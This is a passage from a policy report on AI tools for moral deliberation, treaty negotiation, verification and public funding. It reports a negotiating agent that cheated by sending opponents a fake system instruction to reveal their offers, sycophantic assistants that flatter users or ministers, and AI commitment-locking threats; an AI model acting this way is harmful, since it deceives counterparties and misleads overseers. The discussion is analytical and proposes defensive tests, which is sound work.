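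Consistency is the easiest property to test, and models often fail. The *Nature* paper describes models that gave opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open response. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests for this weakness by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether a model still picks out the same moral features, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

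A fair test must also change details that matter. An assistant should give the same advice whether a company deletes an AI system on a Monday or a Tuesday. But it should explain why it matters whether the company trained the system to say that it feels pain, since that training would make those words much weaker evidence of suffering. A government could require correct responses to, say, 95% of 1,000 pairs of both kinds before it spends money on tests with people.

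The natural test for a mediator is whether opposed sides accept its proposal. The test's main flaw is that it can leave out digital minds. All five people in the worked example could approve a rule that was terrible for the AI systems, which had no vote. Testing whether people endorse a conclusion after reflection has a similar weakness. It also requires a control group that thinks about the question for the same month without AI, to show whether the assistant or the extra time changed people's minds.

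Expert grading suits the minister's assistant best. The experts should include people who disagree about the conclusion, and the contract should pay for good reasoning on both sides. No combination of these tests can certify that a system's moral answers are correct, so governments should treat outright answers as arguments for people to examine and shouldn't give them any authority in a decision.

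### What can go wrong

#### Flattery and persuasion

Training a system to win approval can teach it to tell people what they want to hear. To check for this, testers can pose as two users, one who thinks AI sentience is absurd and one who thinks it is obvious, and ask the same question as each. A good assistant would give both the same main considerations, including the ones they won't like.

The opposite danger is that the assistant changes people's views while appearing only to inform them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said that the character companies give their AI already affects users' attitudes, including attitudes to AI consciousness. Companies have a financial interest in these attitudes. Legal protection for AI systems could be very expensive for them, while a company selling AI companions might profit if customers believed the companions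 had feelings.

Persuasion is hard to distinguish from good deliberation. In the British virtual assembly, support for letting asylum seekers enter more easily rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused such shifts (p = 0.152), but with 200 participants they could have missed a modest effect. The same AI mediator served every group, so any slant would have pushed them all in the same direction. To test for this, a government should randomly assign groups to mediators built on different companies' models. If opinions move in different directions under different models, the mediator is influencing the result.

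AI can also improve political conversations without changing anyone's position. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial in which an assistant suggested messages to one participant in a divisive political conversation. The other participant rated the conversation more highly, both became more willing to let opponents express their views, and their policy positions stayed the same.

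#### Narrower views and deference

If millions of people consult a few similar models, their moral views may become more alike. *MoReBench* found that models favour particular theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty and Bentham's utilitarianism. Flechtner tried to restore variety by giving agents profiles based on real assembly members. The agents started out more diverse than people, but their discussions didn't improve the index. It is safer to get variety from people and to ask AI for the strongest case against the leading position.

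People may also stop thinking for themselves. UAB Reporter mentions studies in which many people preferred AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to the *New York Times* ethics column. As a partial remedy, officials should write down their own opinion before they see anything from the AI, as participants in the Habermas Machine do. They should also have to justify their final decision without citing the system. An agency can measure deference by occasionally including a flawed argument in the advice and counting how many officials notice.

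#### Early lock-in

Settling the status of digital minds too early could be disastrous. If some AI systems are sentient and the law treats them all as property, companies could cause suffering in millions of copies. If the law instead forbids anyone to shut AI systems down, people may be unable to stop a dangerous one.

Governments should prefer reversible rules that expire after a set period, perhaps three years. Statement B does well on reversibility because a later government could restart the stored systems or allow companies to delete them. Lock-in can also happen without a law if new models learn from text that older models wrote. Some panels should therefore deliberate without AI, so that researchers can check whether their conclusions increasingly differ from those of panels that use it.

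#### Whose values

The Habermas Machine's participants all lived in the United Kingdom, and 72% of *MoReBench*'s experts came from the United States or the United Kingdom. An international project would need much broader participation. The *Nature* paper suggests a global effort to develop moral tests for particular cultures. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten OpenAI-funded public participation projects, found that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encouraged alternatives from outside the technology industry. Inviting everyone isn't enough, because some people may decline. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people who distrust AI were especially unwilling to join deliberation led by it, so organisers should offer them a human mediator.

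Even with perfect participation, somebody has to choose whether to give equal weight to people or to countries. Suppose three countries have 100 million, 20 million and 10 million people, and 60% of people in the largest support strong protection for digital minds, compared with 30% in each of the others. Weighting people equally gives 53% support, while weighting countries equally gives 40%. An international tool should publish both figures and each country's results, because a single "global view" would hide this political choice.

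Neither figure includes future generations or the digital minds themselves. Courts appoint guardians to speak for children, and a panel could likewise appoint human advocates for those who can't take part. The advocates could write opinions and critiques alongside everyone else's, and the panel would have to answer them in its final statement.

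## Specifying and testing AI for negotiation

Members of a citizens' panel usually have little reason to hide their opinions, but governments negotiating a treaty have good reasons to hide what they would settle for, and they may break their promises afterwards. AI for negotiation has to deal with both problems, so it needs more than the Habermas Machine's ability to find wording that a group will accept.

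### Delegates, mediators and verification tools

A government could buy three different tools for this work:

- A delegate bargains for one party, and succeeds if that party gets a good deal.
- A neutral mediator hears from every party in confidence, and succeeds if it finds terms that all of them prefer to having no deal.
- A verification tool checks whether the parties keep their promises, and succeeds if it catches violations without exposing other secrets.

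Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how such tools might work. Suppose two states, Norland and Sudland, are negotiating an AI treaty. Following the sketch, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Each government gives its delegate the relevant documents. The delegate asks officials about anything important that the documents leave unclear, such as how much they would give up for more inspections.
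2. Each delegate works out how the talks might go and chooses a strategy.
3. The delegates talk to the mediator separately. The mediator uses what it hears from one side but doesn't pass it on to the other.
4. The mediator searches for terms that both sides would like and proposes them.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal back to its government, with an explanation of what it would cost to get more. It also goes back earlier if an important question comes up and it can't predict what the government would want.
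6. Once the treaty is in force, the two states jointly hire an AI auditor to answer agreed questions, such as whether Sudland has trained a prohibited model. The auditor goes through Sudland's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Its report gives both states its conclusions and says whether anyone appeared to be tampering with the evidence. The operator then deletes Sudland's data.

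If the two states later disagree about what the treaty means, an AI arbitrator could give a quick ruling, with the option of appealing to human judges.

Forethought admits that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need. Making an AI delegate serve its government's real interests is also an unsolved problem. A delegate that has learned to please might tell a minister that an unrealistic demand is achievable. Forethought therefore suggests practising on small matters first, such as the temperature of an office.

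### Trading concessions

Norland and Sudland disagree about two things. Norland wants twelve inspections of data centres a year, and Sudland wants none. Both want time on a shared computing centre. Each state divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much they matter to it. Norland gives 80 to inspections and 20 to computing time, while Sudland gives 30 to inspections and 70 to computing time. In this example, a state that gets half of what it wants on an issue receives half of its points for that issue.

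| Deal | Norland's points | Sudland's points |
|---|---|---|
| Six inspections, computing time shared equally | 50 | 50 |
| Twelve inspections, all computing time for Sudland | 80 | 70 |
| Nine inspections, all computing time for Sudland | 60 | 77.5 |
| No inspections, all computing time for Norland | 20 | 30 |

If each state gives way on the issue it cares about less, both do much better than they would by splitting each issue evenly, although an even split looks fair. The deal with twelve inspections and the deal with nine are both Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal would make one state better off without making the other worse off. The states still have to choose between these two deals, and each prefers a different one.

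A mediator that knew these points could find the efficient deals instantly, but the states have a reason to lie to it. Suppose the mediator picks the efficient deal that makes the two states' scores as equal as possible. If both are honest, it proposes eleven inspections and gives Sudland all the computing time, for about 73 points each. If Sudland claims to care equally about both issues, the mediator proposes nine inspections, which raises Sudland's true score to 77.5 and lowers Norland's to 60. If both states tell this lie, they appear to have identical priorities and no reason to trade. The mediator might then split both issues equally, leaving each state with 50 points.

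### Why private information blocks good deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution even in the simplest kind of negotiation, where a buyer and a seller bargain over one object. In an AI treaty, Sudland might be selling a promise to cancel a large training run. Sudland knows what cancelling would cost it, and Norland knows what the cancellation would be worth, but neither knows the other's figure. If the two figures are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

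- each side does best by reporting its figure honestly, provided the other does too;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider contributes money;
- the deal goes through whenever it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

Suppose the seller's cost *s* and the buyer's value *b* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in billions of dollars. In one of the best possible procedures, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average of the two. To get better terms, the seller generally asks for more than its cost and the buyer generally offers less than its value. In equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its strategy alone, the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. They trade only if *b* is greater than *s* by at least 1/4.

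If cancelling would cost Sudland $400 million and be worth $600 million to Norland, Sudland asks for $517 million and Norland offers $483 million. The deal fails, although both would have gained at $500 million.

To see how much this costs on average, let *x* be the gain from a worthwhile deal, *b* − *s*. The expected gain if every worthwhile deal went through, and the expected gain under the best procedure, are

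∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6  and  ∫₁⸝₄¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64

The best procedure therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. It misses the least valuable 44% of worthwhile deals. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this with a fixed price of 1/2, which each side accepts or refuses. The fixed price captures 75% of the gains and gives neither side a reason to lie. For two governments that distrust each other, that simplicity may be worth losing nine percentage points of the gains.

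The losses can be larger with other distributions of values, but *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed. Treaties usually cover several connected issues, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) lists international agreements among the multi-issue negotiations where the same kind of problem matters.

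#### What a trusted mediator can change

The theorem still applies to an AI mediator that keeps secrets, because it covers even a perfectly trustworthy broker who hears both figures in confidence. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either if the mediator still had to rely on what the parties told it. Forethought accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit the liar. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in situations that the parties can't recognise.

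A mediator can still do a lot. Real negotiators may fall well short of 84%, and a mediator could bring them closer to it. It could also change the conditions that the theorem depends on:

- It could check claims. If Sudland let the mediator read the budget for the training run, Norland would no longer have to take Sudland's word for the cost.
- It could show that a deal is certain to be worthwhile. If everyone knew that cancelling would cost at most $400 million and be worth at least $600 million, a price of $500 million would always work. Credible forecasts of a shared danger might help to establish this.
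- It could bring in outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile deal possible is 1/6, or about $167 million here. That is as much as the two states together would expect to gain, so it makes sense only if the deal also protects other countries.

Checking claims is probably the most promising of these, and it means that the mediator needs some of the abilities of a verification tool.

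### What AI negotiators can do now

#### Agreement without efficiency

AI agents reach agreements easily, but the agreements are often not good. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents from two model families held 160 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible deals, so the researchers could calculate exactly which deals were efficient. On one issue, both sides privately preferred the same option.

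The agents agreed 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. Only one of the 154 agreements (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient. On average, the deals wasted 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. In 76.6% of the deals, the agents missed the best option on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, as if Norland and Sudland both wanted an emergency hotline but signed a treaty without one.

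The agents wasted only slightly less value than a deal drawn at random from those both sides would accept, which wasted 24.1% of the value. They did no better than chance at reaching efficient deals or at noticing the shared interest. Allowing them to mislead the other side made little difference, which suggests that lying wasn't the main cause of these results.

The agents were weakest at working out what the other side wanted. They identified its top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a follow-up test, the researchers showed a model the same transcripts twice and changed only the model's own payoffs. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own payoffs matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed, so it tended to attribute its own priorities to the negotiator. The paper doesn't name the two model families, so it is hard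 to tell how far these results apply to the best current models.

#### Near-perfect efficiency in a supply chain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and got a very different result. A seller and a buyer bargained over the size of an order and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, captured 98.9% of the possible value when they negotiated with copies of themselves. The three weakest captured 91.0% and accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, while the flagships never accepted one.

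The two studies measure different things. An agreement can capture nearly all of the value without being Pareto-efficient, so the 98.9% should be compared with the 79.5% that the agents captured in the five-issue negotiations, not with the 0.7%. The gap is still 19.4 percentage points.

Most of the gap probably comes from what the agents knew. Liang and Xu gave them the formulas for both sides' profits and hid one fact, which had two possible values. An agent could calculate the best order size for each value and then haggle over the payment. In the five-issue negotiations, each agent had to discover the other side's priorities through conversation. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It tested frontier models on 160 shopping, transport, food delivery and rental tasks with hidden preferences. The agents usually reached agreement, but the best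 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 42.3 out of 100, and scores fell further when there were several buyers or sellers.

A treaty is much more like the five-issue negotiations than the supply chain, which favours using a mediator over having two delegates talk directly. Once a mediator has both sides' true priorities, ordinary software can check 3,125 deals in a fraction of a second. Getting those priorities is the difficult part, so a government should concentrate its AI spending there.

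Liang and Xu's agents were also slow to agree, taking about three rounds when the theoretical benchmark was 1.25. With a penalty for each round, they kept only about two-thirds of the possible value. Two AI delegates can exchange three rounds of offers in a minute, so the extra rounds would matter mainly if officials had to approve every offer.

#### What makes a good delegate

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other. The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

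Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, and so earned more overall in negotiations where both sides could gain from trading concessions. In the deals they reached, they took a smaller share of the value than dominant agents did. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics, which did badly because the other agents kept walking away from it. The overall winner analysed its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation.

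Another successful agent cheated by sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, with an assurance that the agent wouldn't see the answers. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a foreign ministry shouldn't rely on that. The model that reads the other side's messages shouldn't have access to the government's walk-away point. A separate program could store that figure and check each proposed deal against it.

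#### How much control people should keep

An AI that acts alone for a person may get better results than one that only gives advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three trading games in groups of three. In one game they could use an advisor, which recommended each move. In another they could use a coach, which commented on a move they had drafted. In the third they could hand a turn to a delegate, which acted without asking. All three assistants ran on the same model.

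Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the maximum possible gain than groups without AI. The advisor and the coach made almost no difference. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% would choose the delegate. Zhu and colleagues found that people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip.

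The evidence for the delegate is weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three tools (p = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. Governments have weeks to consider a proposal, but players had 60 seconds, of which the AI used about ten, so they had little time to consider its advice.

Even so, officials who rewrite a package one clause at a time could easily undo the trades that made it worthwhile. For instance, Norland's negotiators might cut Sudland's computing time to look tough and so lose the inspections. Governments should keep the final decision but vote on the package as a whole, as the US Congress has sometimes done with trade agreements.

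#### Advice on armed conflict

AI does worst in the tests closest to real diplomacy. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace negotiations, asked six leading chatbots for advice on situations drawn from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. Two independent teams of five researchers judged each answer on ten aspects of professional practice (Freeman and Bussemaker, *AI on the Frontline*, 2025). A major fault was that the chatbots gave advice without first asking the basic questions that any human mediator would consider essential.

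IFIT repeated the test a year later. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1 out of 100. ChatGPT came first with 47.0, just short of the pass mark of 50. Gemini, the best in 2025 with 37.8, fell to 30.6.

The scores measure how closely the advice followed IFIT's idea of good practice, not whether it would have led to peace. They may understate what a well-designed product could do, since IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) found that a few extra sentences of instruction reduced the main weaknesses. But a local mediator who opens an ordinary chatbot during a crisis won't have those sentences, so governments should pay for a version that asks the necessary questions by default.

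### Tests before a purchase

Transcripts are a poor guide to quality. The agents in the five-issue negotiations were polite and cooperative but wasted a fifth of the value. Total gains can also mislead. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the possible gains in one version of a trading game, compared with 59% for groups of people. But the agents did this by making generous offers that other agents nearly always accepted. A delegate that bargains this way might do badly against a tough opponent, and the experiment never mixed people with AI.

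Buyers therefore need scenarios in which they know the best deals and the tools don't. The requirements below are suggestions.

| Tool | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Negotiate over several issues with hidden priorities | Captures 90% of the possible joint value and finds shared interests |
| Delegate | Face 1,000 opponents that lie, apply pressure or plant fake instructions | Never accepts a deal worse than walking away, and never reveals its limit |
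| Mediator | Repeat a case with the two states' names swapped | Proposes the same terms |
| Mediator | Have one side exaggerate how much it cares about an issue | The liar gains no more than 2 points out of 100 |
| Mediator | Ask one side to guess the other's secrets from the mediator's messages | Does no better than someone who sees only the proposed terms |
| Verification tool | Hide violations and forged records among genuine ones | Catches 90% of violations, with false alarms in at most 5% of honest cases |

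A delegate that makes no mistakes in 1,000 negotiations probably has an error rate below 0.3%. That is reassuring for routine contracts, but less so for a treaty on which a country's security depends. The mediator in the treaty example would fail the exaggeration test because Sudland gained about five points by lying. A supplier could try other rules for choosing among the efficient deals until the gain from lying was small enough.

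Even a verification tool that passes its test would wrongly flag many honest cases if violations are rare. If 1% of 10,000 cases are violations, the tool would catch 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 honest cases. Only about 15% of its flags would be correct, so a flag should lead to a human inspection, not directly to sanctions.

The states being checked will also try to deceive the tool. Forethought considers reliable confidential verification harder than the other tools, and suggests building prototypes that try to distinguish genuine records from a fake set. Legal and financial audits would be good places to practise, because human auditors can check the results.

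### How negotiation tools could do harm

#### A stronger model taking more of the gains

A state with a better AI delegate may get most of the benefit from every deal. Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 negotiate with the weaker GPT-5-mini, changing which model was the seller shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points.

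In the treaty example, a better delegate for Sudland might get nine inspections instead of twelve. Norland would lose 20 points, although it would still prefer the treaty to an equal split of both issues. Both deals are Pareto-efficient, so a test that measured only efficiency would score them the same.

However, the more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. Two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiating with each other together captured nearly all of the possible value, but as a seller against other companies' flagship models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. How the agents split the value depended most on their patience, which the experimenters set in the prompt and told both sides. An AI delegate's instructions may therefore matter as much as the model it runs on, at least if the other side believes them.

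Better delegates can also help the people they negotiate with. Zhu and colleagues found that players who weren't using AI gained 21.6% more when others in their group used delegates, because the delegates proposed better trades. Governments shouldn't count on this, since an agent instructed to take as much as possible may behave very differently. Two states could protect themselves by using the same model, or by agreeing in advance on the rule a mediator will use to divide the gains. Whether a state should give its rivals access to its best model is a separate question about power.

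#### Collusion and coup plots

Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the rest of society, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. Confidentiality makes both easier. Verification tools could also strengthen price-fixing cartels, which often collapse because members secretly undercut one another. A tool that proves everyone is complying would remove that weakness, as it would for an arms control treaty. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes more generally that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others.

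Forethought replies that the benefits are very large and include helping the rest of society to organise against such groups. It also expects somebody to build these tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. That is a good reason for careful people to get involved early, but a weaker reason for governments to fund every kind of tool. If confidential mediators will be built anyway, public money might do more good if it is spent on safeguards.

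One sensible safeguard is to disclose the agreement but keep the evidence secret. Norland and Sudland need to hide their priorities and their data centres' records from each other, but they don't usually need to hide the treaty from their own citizens. Some diplomacy depends on secret terms, as when the United States privately promised in 1962 to remove missiles from Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis. In such cases, the law could require the operator of a mediator to show the terms to a court or a committee of legislators. Companies should have no such exception. A competition authority should see any agreement between them, because an agreement among AI companies to slow down for safety might otherwise be hard to distinguish from one to keep prices high.

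#### Credible threats

Some AI systems may be able to make commitments that others can check, for example by handing control to a successor that has to follow fixed instructions. This could make cooperation much easier. A state could, for instance, commit to stop training large models if and only if its rival had made the same commitment.

It could also make threats more dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between advanced AI systems, gives an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. If checking takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. A state could similarly commit to launching a cyberattack unless its rival gave way, and the threat would be credible because nobody could call it off.

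The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One version replaces a real war with a simulated one. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 40 of that value. The winner of a real war would take the remaining 60, so each state can expect 30. If they simulate the war instead and honour the result, the winner takes all 100 and each can expect 50.

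However, making conflict less destructive may encourage larger demands. Sudland might demand 50% if failed negotiations would lead to war, but 70% if they would lead only to a simulation. Norland would then be better off refusing to take part. The researchers are therefore trying to find conditions under which one side's participation wouldn't lead the other to demand more. The states might also disagree about which simulation to use, and the loser would have to be willing to honor the result.

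Governments can take simpler precautions now. They shouldn't let a delegate make an irreversible commitment, and they could agree to register any automatic commitments with a neutral body, which would activate them only after checking that they are compatible. In the 60% example, that body would see the conflict before either demand became binding, but it wouldn't stop a state from making threats outside the system.

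### Favouring defence

Forethought uses "defense-favoured" for coordination tools chosen and designed to bring the benefits of cooperation while limiting the scope for abuse. The term is imprecise, and Forethought says it isn't yet confident which tools are best. It lists open facilitation of group discussions and "charter tech" among the safer ones. Charter tech examines a set of rules and predicts how people might exploit them. Treaty drafters could use it to look for loopholes before signing, but it would also help people who want to exploit them, so Forethought wants it to be widely available.

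Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin had applied similar reasoning to cooperative skills in a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They pointed out that understanding others makes it easier to deceive them, and that the ability to commit to peace also makes it possible to commit to coercion. They therefore recommended "differential progress on cooperative intelligence", meaning a focus on the skills that reliably make society better off. This extends MacAskill's idea, because it requires people to separate beneficial skills from harmful ones within a capability that Forethought's note classes as helpful.

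Nobody knows how far developers can advance beneficial cooperative capabilities without also advancing harmful ones, and the Cooperative AI Foundation invites research on this question. Researchers have begun some of the necessary measurement. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, which compares arrangements for sustaining cooperation between AI agents when each could gain by acting selfishly.

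For now, governments can favour tools whose benefits don't depend on one side outwitting the other. A mediator that finds an overlooked shared interest helps both parties, but a delegate that can guess the other side's walk-away point mostly moves value to its own side. The same ability would help an extortionist. Public tests should therefore report separately how much value a tool creates and how much it takes from the other side, and public funding should reward only the value created.

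## Paying for the helpful capabilities

Private customers already buy some of the helpful capabilities, and governments should save their money for the rest.

### What the market already supplies

Short-range forecasting attracts plenty of private money. In September 2026 the London start-up Mantic raised $25 million. One of its investors said in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) that hedge funds and trading firms were especially eager for its forecasts because they can profit from them immediately. A year earlier Mantic had raised $4 million from backers that included the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported that Sooth Labs, a newer company founded by former Meta employees, was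 seeking about $50 million. Starting out can cost far less. Cassi raised £500,000 in its first round, according to Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised it, and its system matched superforecasters seven months later.

Governments can buy from these companies too. Mantic has worked for the British government, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic also sells a large American company scenarios of how regulation in its sector might develop. A ministry that wants to know the likely oil price in March therefore doesn't need a public programme to find out.

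Prediction markets have no good way to collect causal forecasts about policies, which are often the forecasts decision-makers most need, as the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute explains in *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"*. The markets also give people little reason to forecast rare or distant events. A trader certain of a 20% profit on a question that resolves in 20 years would earn less than 1% a year. And successful traders have a motive to keep secret the reasoning that a minister needs to see.

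An AI delegate is easy to sell because it gets its owner a better deal. A neutral mediator between states is harder to sell because it helps both sides equally, has perhaps a few dozen possible customers, and might go years between major treaties. Ethical deliberation has even less of a market, since many of the people it could benefit are not yet born and digital minds have no money. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects AI companies to fix the errors that customers notice. Its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning predicts that many subtler errors and biases will remain because they don't hurt sales.

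Philanthropy fills a little of the gap. The planned budget for that request for proposals was $8–10 million, less than half of Mantic's latest funding round. Coefficient Giving then closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and told applicants that it would support fewer projects than announced, though it continues to make important forecasting grants through other funds. The sums for coordination tools are smaller still. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000–50,000 for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 new fellows. This money pays for research and prototypes, but it won't produce a mediator that a foreign ministry could trust with its secrets.

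### Four ways to pay

MacAskill's Forethought note suggests four ways for governments to pay for these capabilities. The least familiar is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a stated specification.

| Instrument | Who loses money if the tool fails | What the government must specify first | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
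| Grant or subsidy | The government | The work and the team | Early research, and data or tests that nobody can sell |
| Prize | The developers, including those who lose to a better entry | A test and a deadline | Attempts are cheap and many people might succeed |
| Advance market commitment | The developer, until the tool passes and customers order it | Test, price, quantity and expiry date | The product is clear but its future sales are not |
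| Building in-house | The government | Very little, and it can change course | Secrecy or neutrality rules out a private supplier |

Economists call the first and last of these push funding, because they pay for effort, and the middle two pull funding, because they pay for results. A government that gives grants has to pick promising projects even though the applicants know much more about their projects' chances than it does. Pull funding avoids some of that guesswork, but Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, recommend using it to supplement research grants, not replace them.

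Grants work best before a project has anything to sell. Open Philanthropy supported Mantic before venture capitalists invested $25 million in it. Nobody can know whether Mantic would have raised that money without the grant, but a second grant now would be hard to justify.

**Prizes** are good value when entrants need little capital. Metaculus (2026) offers $175,000 a year across its tournaments for forecasting bots, and the winner of the last Metaculus Cup spent only a couple of thousand dollars on the system. Expensive projects need much larger prizes. If ten equally good teams would each have to spend $500,000, a single prize must exceed $5 million for all of them to have a financial reason to enter. Funders also pay a prize only once, for a tool that already exists, so the winner has no further reason to help anyone use it.

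**Building in-house** suits a mediator between rival states, since neither side would confide in a company based in the other's country. It is also the only lawful choice if the underlying model exceeds the limit on AI research ability. The project should normally adapt and host an existing model rather than train its own, which would quickly become outdated.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

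The best-documented advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the vaccine alliance Gavi launched the scheme in 2009.

Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each company received a share of the $1.5 billion fund equal to the share it promised of the 200 million doses needed each year. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. The fund paid this out as an extra $3.50 a dose until the money ran out, after about 64 million of the 300 million doses in each contract. Kremer and colleagues explain that the money had to depend on promised capacity because, with a plain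 subsidy per dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2016 countries were receiving over 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, cite an estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. The dispute is about what would have happened without the commitment, which they say nobody knows.

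Even Gavi's own final evaluation found no evidence that the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines sped up the development of new vaccines in the pipeline, although the scheme did lead manufacturers to develop cheaper multi-dose vials. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that rival products were already in development.

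The evidence for faster access is better. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis* reports that after three years, about twice as many rich countries as poor ones had the new vaccine, compared with nearly nine times as many for its predecessor. According to a Gavi document, poor countries got the vaccine one year after rich countries, when the typical delay is ten years. The commitment probably sped up access, although demand might have been high anyway, as the final evaluation acknowledges, and two vaccines can differ in many ways.

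MSF calculates that Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, while the Serum Institute of India, which sold a cheaper vaccine, received only $75 million. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract. By MSF's figures, about $187 million remained. MSF thinks a lower price would have been enough. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but calculate that $3.50 was still a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, because a refusal would have led to many deaths.

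Quantity was just as hard to set. MSF attributes shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 to early demand forecasts that were too low. Gavi's evaluation found that Gavi's own forecasts were generally too optimistic, which made manufacturers trust them less.

The capacity problem that the vaccine scheme solved mostly disappears with software, because a company with a working forecasting tool can serve another fifty ministries without building a factory. Invention matters more, and the vaccine scheme is weak evidence that advance commitments encourage it. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) presents Operation Warp Speed as a more hopeful example. This American programme ordered $29.2 billion of COVID-19 vaccines, mostly before approval. It launched in May 2020, and the first vaccine it had backed received emergency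 authorisation that December. But demand was already enormous, and the vaccines built on decades of publicly funded research. Sponsors should therefore combine advance purchases of AI tools with research grants, and expect the purchases to help more with adoption than with discovery.

### A draft commitment for policy forecasts

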